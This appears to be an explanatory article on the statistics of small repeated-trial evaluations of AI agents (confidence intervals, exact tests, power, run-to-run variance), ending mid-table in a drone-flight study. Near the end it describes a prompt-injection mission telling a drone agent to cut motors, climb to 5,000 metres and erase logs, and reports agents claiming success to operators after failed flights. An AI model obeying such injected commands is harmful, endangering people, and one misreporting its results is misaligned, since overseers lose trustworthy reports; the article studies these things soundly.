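# Small repeated-trial experiments on AI agents: why their results are rarely conclusive and how to report them honestly

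## What a handful of trials can and cannot show

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action until it finishes or runs out of time. Researchers test agents by setting them tasks, such as fixing a bug or handling a customer's refund, and recording whether each attempt succeeds. Some also test how often an attacker can turn an agent away from its task. Because a single attempt may last two hours and every call to the model costs money, many studies repeat each test only three to ten times before comparing models or types of attack. In the 1920s and 1930s, statisticians worked out most of what such small counts can support, and it is less than many readers of these studies would expect.

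A trial is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. Everything about a trial other than the model and the task is its configuration. This includes the prompt, the tools, usually a limit on time or spending, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model act as an agent by running its tool calls and returning the results. A cell is the set of all trials that share the same model, task and configuration. If a team runs each of four models five times on each of six tasks, all with the same configuration, it has 24 cells of five trials.

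### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Two trials in the same cell diverge at the first draw that comes out differently.

Hosted models still vary at temperature 0, even though the software always takes the most probable token, as the AI company Thinking Machines Lab points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. LMSYS describes the main cause in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give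 a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the software picks.

A changed token affects an agent more than a chatbot that answers once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Because everything an agent has written or read shapes what it writes next, these early differences grew into different strategies for solving the task. Tools can also add randomness, for example when a program responds more slowly in one trial than in another.

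Success in a trial is therefore partly a matter of chance. A researcher wants to know the underlying rate, which is the share of trials that would succeed if someone repeated the same cell indefinitely, but nobody can observe it directly. Outcomes differ between repeats of the same cell (run-to-run variation), and most of the arithmetic below concerns these differences. Underlying rates also differ between tasks (between-task variation), which researchers cannot measure by repeating a single task, however many times they do it.

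### Existence, rate and comparison

People use trials of agents to support three kinds of claim, which need very different amounts of evidence. An existence claim is that something can happen, such as that this agent can leak a password. A rate claim is about how often it happens. A comparison claim is that it happens more often in one group of trials than in another.

One trial can show that an agent is able to do something, provided that the scoring is right. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MOBILECYBENCH*, asked agents to find security flaws in Android apps and scored them with hidden checks, each of which tests whether the app still keeps one of its security guarantees. A check fires when the agent has broken that guarantee, so one success is enough to show that the agent can break it. They also replayed a do-nothing attack in all 25 combinations of app and attack setting to make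 sure that the checks did not fire by themselves, and no check fired.

Never seeing an outcome in a handful of trials is weak evidence that it cannot happen. Zhang and colleagues caution that checks that find nothing do not make an app secure, and running only a few trials is a further reason for caution. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails all three of three trials 51% of the time, and all five of five trials 33% of the time.

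A single trial gives almost no information about an agent's success rate, since one success is compatible with nearly any underlying rate. Comparing two rates is harder still, because the errors in both estimates affect the difference. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same distinction for safety tests, which can be large enough to put a ceiling on one model's rate of harmful behavior but still too small to tell two models apart.

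Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example from her own work. In a single run over five tasks, one configuration of a coding agent beat another by 0.054 in average score, and by 0.300 on one of the tasks. When Jarmak ran both configurations three more times, the average lead shrank to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero. The whole original lead had come from one unusually low score on the task with the 0.300 gap. In the repeat runs, both configurations scored 0.800 on that task every time.

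### From a count to a range of rates

The usual model for counts of successes is the binomial distribution. Suppose that a cell has underlying rate $p$ and that a researcher runs $n$ trials. The probability of exactly $x$ successes is

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x},$$

where $\binom{n}{x}$ is the number of ways to choose which $x$ of the $n$ trials succeed. With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 5$, the most likely result is three successes, but it turns up only 35% of the time. The same agent succeeds five times out of five in 8% of such experiments, and at most once in 9%.

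The model assumes that every trial in the cell has the same underlying rate and that the outcome of one trial does not affect or predict the outcome of another. Neither assumption can be taken for granted. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), a study of coding agents on hosted models, warns that a provider can change the version, load or routing behind a model's name at any time, so the rate may drift during an experiment.

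A researcher can also use the binomial model in reverse, to compute a range for the underlying rate from the observed count. This range is called a confidence interval. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying rate. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the rate lies in one particular interval.

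Two intervals are in common use for small counts. (The textbook one, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, shrinks to zero width when all trials succeed or all fail.) Edwin Wilson published the first in 1927. His interval contains every rate $p$ for which the observed share $\hat p = x/n$ lies within $z = 1.96$ standard errors of $p$, with the standard error worked out from $p$ itself and not from the observed share. Solving for $p$ gives

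$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}.$$

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the other in 1934. It uses the binomial probabilities directly. The lower limit $L$ is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit $U$ is the rate at which a count that low, or lower, would have a probability of 2.5%:

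$$\sum_{j=x}^{n} \binom{n}{j} L^j (1-L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{n}{j} U^j (1-U)^{n-j} = 0.025.$$

If an agent succeeds in all five of five trials, the upper limit is 100% by either method. Wilson's lower limit simplifies to $n/(n+z^2) = 5/8.84$, or about 57%. For Clopper-Pearson, five is the highest possible count, so the first equation becomes $L^5 = 0.025$, which gives a lower limit of about 48%. Five successes in five trials are therefore compatible with an agent that fails nearly half the time.

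With no successes in three trials, such as when an agent resists an attack all three times, the lower limit on the success rate is 0. Wilson's upper limit is $z^2/(n+z^2) = 3.84/6.84$, about 56%, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/3}$, about 71%. The attack might therefore still work more than half the time.

| Successes | Wilson 95% interval | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
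| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 56% | 0% to 71% |
| 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |

Clopper and Pearson's interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the underlying rate, but it is wider as a result. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below it at particular rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's interval, or a Bayesian one, for small tests of language models. Hofer and Held (2022), in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, scored eleven intervals on width and coverage together, and Wilson's was among the best. In some settings the guarantee matters more than the width. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013)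 notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals. Either method is suitable for agent trials, as long as the researcher chooses one before seeing which gives the more favourable result.

### No successes at all

When something happens in none of $n$ trials, as is common in safety studies, the rule of three gives $3/n$ as a rough 95% upper limit for its underlying rate $p$. The probability of no events in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. A team that sees no leak in 300 trials can put the leak rate below about 1%.

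The approximation works only when $p$ is small, so $n$ must be large. At 30 trials the rule gives 10% and the exact calculation gives 9.5%, which is close enough. At ten trials the figures are 30% and 26%, and at five they are 60% and 45%. At three trials the rule gives 100%, which is no limit at all, while the exact figure is 63%. That is lower than the 71% above because this calculation puts the whole 5% error on one side, whereas the Clopper-Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end. Below about 30 trials it is better to compute the exact limit, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which takes no longer.

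### Comparing two cells by counting

The standard small-sample method for comparing two cells is Fisher's exact test. Suppose agent A succeeds in three trials out of three and agent B in none out of three. If the agents had the same underlying success rate, the three successes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six trials, which gives $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ possible arrangements. In one of these, all three successes go to A, and in another, all three go to B. The probability of a split this lopsided in either direction is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

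This number is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. Three against none is the most extreme result possible with three trials per cell, so Fisher's test can never find a significant difference at that size. A researcher who had committed in advance to predicting that A would do better could count just one of the two extreme splits, which would give a p-value of exactly 0.05.

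Fisher's test is strict with tables this small because it treats the total number of successes as fixed. Some exact tests let the total vary. Two cells with the same success rate $p$ produce a split of three against none with probability $2p^3(1-p)^3$, which is never more than 1/32, so such a test gives the same table a p-value of 0.03. When the choice of test determines whether a result is significant, there is too little data to support a strong conclusion.

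With five trials per cell, significance becomes possible, but only for a gap of at least four successes.

| Successes out of five, A against B | Splits at least as lopsided, out of all splits | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 0 | 2 of 252 | 0.008 |
| 5 against 1 | 10 of 210 | 0.048 |
| 4 against 0 | 10 of 210 | 0.048 |
| 5 against 2 | 20 of 120 | 0.17 |
| 3 against 0 | 20 of 120 | 0.17 |
| 4 against 1 | 52 of 252 | 0.21 |

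In the row for four successes against one, two identical agents whose ten trials included five successes would produce a gap that large about one time in five, even though 80% against 20% looks decisive in a bar chart. Doubling the trials to ten per cell helps less than one might hope. The difference is then statistically significant only if the gap is at least six successes, or five if one cell is at zero or ten.

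### How small the cells are in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most papers on agents run each task once. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran fifteen models once on each of 24 everyday, office and technical tasks under each condition, and states that its design does not measure consistency across reruns. Zhang and colleagues ran every cell twice and counted it as a success if either run succeeded. HarnessTax, a 2026 comparison of scaffolds that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discuss, averaged three attempts per task. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) ran five trials per cell, 420 in all, to test how well agents that operate Android phones resist prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of doing its task.

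Studies with small cells can still be useful. With one trial on each of many tasks, a researcher can estimate a model's average over those tasks, since the luck in individual trials partly cancels out. Problems arise when someone treats a single cell, or a small group of cells, as a measurement of its own.

### Power, and what a null result means

Power is the chance that an experiment detects a true difference of a given size. It depends on the number of trials, the size of the difference and the significance threshold. If two agents have true success rates of 80% and 20%, a very large difference for this field, and each runs five trials, Fisher's test gives a significant result only 38% of the time under the binomial model. With rates of 90% and 10%, power rises to 74%. With three trials per agent, power is zero whatever the rates, because no possible outcome is significant.

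One can also fix the power, usually at 80%, and solve for the smallest detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference the experiment has that chance of detecting. For two cells of five trials each, it is about 83 percentage points, whether the rates are about 8% and 92% or 0% and 83%. Few true differences in agent experiments are that large.

Studying rare events takes many more trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a model that behaves unsafely in 1% of cases and a successor that halves the rate. Detecting the improvement with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would give a 23% chance of detecting it.

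Small numbers of trials can also mislead when scoring isn't pass-or-fail. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, scored on a continuous scale. They tested six combinations of agent software and model, running each 52 times. When they compared combinations using only three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the combinations apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

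A non-significant result from a small experiment is not evidence that two agents are equal. If their true success rates are 80% and 20%, an experiment with five trials each will miss the difference more often than it finds it. Even identical counts are weak evidence of equality. If two agents each succeed three times out of five, the Wilson interval for both runs from 23% to 88%, so one could have a true rate of 30% and the other 80%. A researcher who wants to argue that two agents perform alike needs enough trials to rule out every difference that would matter, which is usually more than it takes to find a large difference. Jarmak recommends deciding on the smallest difference that would matter before the experiment starts, and giving no verdict if the design cannot detect it.

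Significant results from experiments with low statistical power tend to exaggerate the true effect. With five trials per cell, only gaps of 80 or 100 percentage points can be significant. If the true gap is 60 points, the significant experiments will show an average gap of about 86 points. If the true gap is 20 points, with rates of 60% and 40%, about one experiment in 20 will be significant, and each of those will show a gap at least four times too large. In roughly one in 29 of those significant experiments, the worse agent will be ahead. Readers who see only the significant results will think every effect is huge.

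Picking the best of several variants has the same effect, with or without a significance test, because the top score is usually partly luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which reports some 5,000 runs of small coding agents, includes first-round screens with 96 runs per variant. Three modified agents led their screens, and the team then tested each on new tasks. Two of the gains vanished (−0.35 and −0.39 points). The third was 4.10 points, large relative to the run-to-run variation, but it did not pass the team's test across different code repositories, and they declined to call it an improvement.

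## Sixty thousand coding runs: how far a score moves when nothing has changed

Most published scores for agents are averages over many tasks, which should be steadier than a single cell of five trials. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how steady they are on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and automated tests check the fix. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers suggest.

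A run is one pass through all 500 tasks, and its score is the share of tasks solved. The team made ten runs of each of the twelve combinations, which comes to 60,000 trials, or 6,000 cells of ten trials each. The table gives each combination's average score over its ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
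|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Two runs would typically differ by less, because the gap between the highest and lowest of ten draws is wider than the gap between two, even when only chance is at work. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found that an earlier draft of their work had mistakenly compared a spread over six groups with a difference between two runs. Chance alone makes a spread over six about 2.25 times as large as a difference between two, and a spread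 over ten about 2.7 times as large. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ten runs will typically span 4.6 points, while two runs will typically differ by 1.7, which is the relevant figure for comparing two single-run scores.

Scores still varied from run to run at temperature 0. None of the six standard deviations fell and four rose, but the rises may be chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation (the 95% interval is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate). Temperature 0 clearly made DeepSWE-preview worse, by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

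### How identical starts reach opposite ends

The tiny rounding differences that remain at temperature 0 do change text. Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 went on to give his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the lab switched to arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines made the server slower, taking 42 seconds in a speed test with a smaller model, compared with 26 for the usual software.

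Trials of the same agent also diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two trials first differed at a median of token 5 at the suggested temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. This first difference fell within the first 1% of a trial's full record, which includes tool output.

Bjarnason and colleagues follow one pair of trials in detail. The task was to add a method to the code that splits long lists into pages in the web framework Django. Two trials of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one agent planned to search for the relevant class, and the other planned to check Django's source code. The first agent guessed a file and searched only there, while the second searched the whole directory. The first found the right file but inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second read more of the surrounding code and solved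 the task.

This explains how two trials in one cell can end differently, but not which tasks have unstable outcomes, since nearly all trials split early, even on tasks that the agent solves every time.

An agent's results can also vary for reasons other than sampling and server arithmetic. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, removed both sources of variation for three models that operate a desktop computer, by using temperature 0 and batch-independent arithmetic. Over three runs of each task, one model, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded in 29.0% of trials but solved only 20.5% of tasks all three times. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer environment. In a separate test, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when the team made cosmetic changes to the environment between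 trials.

Vague instructions matter as well, since an agent may read them differently from one trial to the next. When the team rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, GPT-5's score rose from 45.4% to 57.6% on the same measure. But they took those criteria from the scripts that grade the tasks, so some of the gain may come from telling the agent what the grader would check.

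### Solving a task once, at least once, or every time

Researchers use three related measures to summarise repeated trials. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ tasks, each cell has $m$ trials, and the agent succeeds in $c_i$ of the trials on task $i$. Then pass@1 is the average success rate, the mean of $c_i/m$ over tasks. The other two measures concern $k$ attempts at each task. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all of them do:

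$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \binom{m-c_i}{k}}{N\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\sum_i \binom{c_i}{k}}{N\binom{m}{k}}.$$

Both sums run over the tasks. For each task there are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to select $k$ of its $m$ trials, and $\binom{m-c_i}{k}$ of those selections contain only failures. If an agent solved a task in three of ten trials, there are 252 ways to select five trials, and 21 of those selections contain no success. The task therefore scores 92% on pass@5. It scores zero on pass^5, because no selection of five trials can contain only successes when the agent succeeded three times.

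For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Pass@5 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test each proposed fix and ask again, while a company that lets the agent act unsupervised needs something closer to pass^5. The gap between pass@$k$ and pass^$k$ widens as $k$ grows. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for a desktop agent built on GPT-5.

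The three figures also indicate how much success rates differ between tasks. If every task had an underlying success rate of 34.4%, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, all three figures would be 34.4%. The real agent is between these extremes. On average, in five trials per task, it fails every time on 47% of tasks, succeeds every time on 15.5%, and has mixed results on the other 37%.

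### Where the 1.5 points come from

The same spread of rates determines how much a benchmark score moves from run to run. Let $p_i$ be the agent's underlying rate on task $i$. A single pass-or-fail outcome on that task has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the outcomes on different tasks are independent, their variances add, and since the score is their sum divided by $N$, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)} = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{N}},$$

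where the bar means an average over tasks. If all 500 tasks had a rate of 34.4%, the average of $p(1-p)$ would be 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226, and the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{0.226/500}$, about 2.1 percentage points.

The observed figure was 1.5 points. It is lower because $p(1-p)$ is largest at a rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so tasks that the agent always or never solves add no run-to-run variation at all. In general,

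$$\overline{p(1-p)} = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

which means that the more the tasks differ from one another, the steadier the score is on a rerun. The pass figures provide a rough check. If the agent never solved 47% of the tasks, always solved 15.5%, and had an even chance on the remaining 37%, its average would be 34% and its run-to-run standard deviation 1.4 points.

One of the twelve combinations fits less well. For Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, the standard deviation was 1.8 points, close to the 1.9 that equal success rates on all tasks would produce, and it is hard to believe that all 500 tasks were equally difficult. The estimate comes from only ten runs and may be too high by chance. Or outcomes within a run may not have been independent, because something affecting the whole run, such as server load, shifted the results of many tasks together.

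How far a score moves depends heavily on the number of tasks. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own scaffolds for playing unfamiliar puzzle games. They then evaluated one finished scaffold ten times on the same 20 games, and the standard deviation of its score was 3.99 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

### How many runs a comparison needs

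Suppose two agents each make $n$ runs of the same benchmark, and each agent's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between their average scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a power of 80%, the true difference $\Delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. So $\Delta$ has to be at least 2.80 standard errors, and solving for $n$ gives

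$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, detecting a 2-point difference requires 8.8 runs per agent, which rounds up to nine. Detecting a 1-point difference requires 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Counting both agents, that is 9,000 trials on SWE-Bench-Verified for a 2-point difference and 36,000 for a 1-point difference. These numbers depend heavily on $\sigma$. Across the range that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a 1-point gain takes from 8 to 51 runs.

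By the same formula, the smallest difference detectable with one run per agent is about 5.9 points. An agent with a true lead of 2 points would lose about 17% of single-run comparisons, and one with a true lead of 1 point would lose about 32%. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) observed similar loss rates in *ReasonBENCH*, where they repeated each test of reasoning methods 30 times. On questions that require combining several facts, the best method beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs.

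At the low end, the calculation understates the number of runs needed because it treats $\sigma$ as known. Bjarnason and colleagues' table lists two runs per agent for a 5-point gain and one run for a 10-point gain. A single run gives no estimate of $\sigma$. With two runs per agent, a test that estimates $\sigma$ from the data requires a gap of 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. Designs this small work only if an earlier experiment with similar agents on the same benchmark provides $\sigma$.

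### More repeats or more tasks

A more serious limit is that nine runs per agent can show which agent does better on these 500 tasks, but not which would do better on 500 other GitHub issues. Repeating a task gives no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger pool and splits the uncertainty in two. With $K$ trials on each of $N$ tasks, the variance of the average score is

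$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{K}\right).$$

The first term is between-task variation and the second is run-to-run variation. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding repeats shrinks only the second. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the average of 34.4% and the standard deviation of 1.5 points imply that the two kinds of variation are about equal, at roughly 0.11 each. This gives the following standard errors, in percentage points.

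| Trials per task | For these 500 tasks | For other tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

The 2.1 in the first row is the same figure that was too high for a rerun. It is correct for a single run when the tasks themselves are a sample, because the two parts of the variance add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Tasks that come in related groups need a further correction. The values in the right-hand column barely change after the fifth trial.

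Repeated trials therefore help most when the question concerns a fixed set of tasks, or when many tasks have middling success rates. In Miller's example, the tasks' underlying success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the run-to-run variance is twice the between-task variance. Running two trials per task instead of one cuts the score's total variance by a third, four trials cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

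When two models are compared on the same tasks, any difficulty they share cancels out, leaving variation across tasks in the gap between their success rates and run-to-run variation in each model. Using illustrative values for these quantities and 198 questions, Miller finds that running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited trials would reduce it only to 6.6. Using the same 1,980 trials per model on 1,980 different questions would reduce it to 4.2.

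Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get steadier scores. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes 0% or 100%. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples, so the total stays the same and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

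In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on real data. They had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times with each of two versions of the prompt, and an online judge scored all 15,840 programs. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Because so few problems had mixed results, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

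Zhou and colleagues also show that treating 99 problems with five attempts each as 495 independent results produces the wrong interval. It was about half the correct width for a claim about new problems, and about twice the correct width for a claim about these 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate.

These models each wrote a single program without tools, at a temperature of 0.3, so the percentages do not apply to agents. The split for DeepSWE-preview suggests that repeated trials may help more with agents, since unlimited trials would narrow its interval by about 29%, though most people would expect a much larger reduction.

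Cost can favour repeats, because a good new task is expensive to write and check. If creating a task costs $c_{\text{task}}$ and one trial costs $c_{\text{trial}}$, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise use of a fixed budget is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{trial}}}}.$$

On their benchmark, five repeats are the best choice when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as one attempt. With the even split of DeepSWE-preview, the ratio is about 25. In *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, the model Claude Opus 5.5 in the scaffold Claude Code cost an average of $17.18 per task. At that price and a ratio of 25, a new task would have to cost around $430 for five repeats to be the best choice.

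Whatever the costs, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three repeats on some of the tasks, because a single trial per task can't separate the two parts of the variance. The pilot shows whether more repeats are worth running.

### Consistency as a result in itself

Repeats can also measure how consistent an agent is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score each task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of trials that succeeded, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if its trials all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$, the score is the run-to-run part of the variance on a different scale. For 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that accuracy had risen but reliability, which they define to include consistency and several other properties, had improved only slightly.

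With few trials, the consistency score is too high on average. A task with an underlying rate of 50% should score 0, but three trials cannot split evenly, and the task's expected score is 0.33. With five trials, it is 0.20. Consistency scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies ran the same number of trials per task.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation $r$, the share of the variance in single-trial scores that comes from real differences between cells. The average of $n$ trials per cell has reliability $nr/(1+(n-1)r)$. Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold, takes four trials per cell if $r$ is 0.5 and 16 if $r$ is 0.2. The correlation has to be calculated separately for each task, because pooling tasks would count the differences between easy and hard ones as differences between cells. The value of $r$ also depends on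 which agents are compared. A mixture of very good and very bad agents produces a high $r$ without making it easier to separate two similar ones.

Averages can hide how inconsistent an agent is on individual tasks. In *PLE*, which gives partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5's average over the whole benchmark had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.8 points across three runs in each scaffold. Over the same three runs, its scores in a single cell spanned 15.4 points on average, and at least 30 points in 105 of 595 cells.

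### Differences that repeats leave in place

Repeating trials averages out luck, but not an effect present in every trial. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes such an effect. The company's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks for agents, at six computing resource settings, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. At the strictest setting, the server stopped a task's software as soon as it exceeded the resources listed for that task. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

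Part of the reason was that infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. This had a limited effect because most of the interrupted trials were likely to fail anyway, and the score hardly changed up to three times the listed resources. Beyond that point, agents began to succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, so generous limits in effect make the test easier. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten trials each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, which is as large as the run-to-run standard deviations in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment.

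Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the computing set-ups are documented and matched. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the company's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces two coding models, averages four runs of each benchmark to reduce infrastructure noise. This halves the random part of the error but does not reduce any advantage a competitor's score gets from a machine with more memory.

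The scaffold can matter far more than the hardware. In nano-agent at the suggested temperatures, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE-preview was trained with, Devstral-2 led by half a point. Ten runs of 500 tasks are enough to measure both gaps precisely, but not to determine which model is better.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent trials from 22 benchmarks to see how general this problem is. They scored rankings from 0 to 1 by how far they reflect lasting differences rather than the particular tasks or scaffolds tested. Rankings of complete systems (a model plus its scaffold) scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84. In the subset of the data whose designs they list, each benchmark was run with only two or three scaffolds, and adding any number of similar tasks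 would have raised the scores for model rankings by at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected score for ranking models across different kinds of agent work from 0.44 to 0.75.

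## Drone missions: five flights per model, mission and autopilot

A coding score averaged over 500 tasks can be fairly steady even with one trial per task. Many studies of agents have far fewer tasks and print each task's result in a table, which invites readers to compare single cells. Ramos-Silva and Burke (2026) published such a table for drones in *A Universal Large Language Model*. They built a server that lets a language model fly a drone by calling tools, such as those for taking off or reading the altitude, and had models from four companies fly the same missions in a simulator.

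The core of the experiment covers eleven models, eight missions and two autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. An autopilot is the onboard software that keeps a drone stable and carries out commands. Each model flew each mission five times on each autopilot, which makes 176 combinations, or cells, and 880 trials, of which 863 received a score. Two of the eleven models are the same model, Grok 4.20, with reasoning on and off. A model with reasoning on writes out its thinking before it acts.

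Six of the eight missions are routine: take off, hold for about ten seconds and land (Mission 1); fly to a point 60 metres north (2); fly a square (3); give the autopilot a list of waypoints and have it fly them (4); fly out and come back using the autopilot's return-home function (5); and change an autopilot setting and change it back (7). The other two test safety, and an agent passes them if the dangerous action does not happen. Mission 8 is a request to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the geofence, a boundary on the map that the server enforces. Mission 9 is a prompt injection with instructions to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs.

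A program computes each verdict from the drone's recorded position, the server's log and the commands that reached the autopilot. It ignores the model's own report of the flight, which is unreliable. An earlier version of the paper counted 123 failures across all campaigns, and the model had reported success to its operator in 62 of them.

| Campaign | Design | Scored trials |
|---|---|---|
| Core, ArduPilot | 11 models, 8 missions, 5 flights each | 434 |
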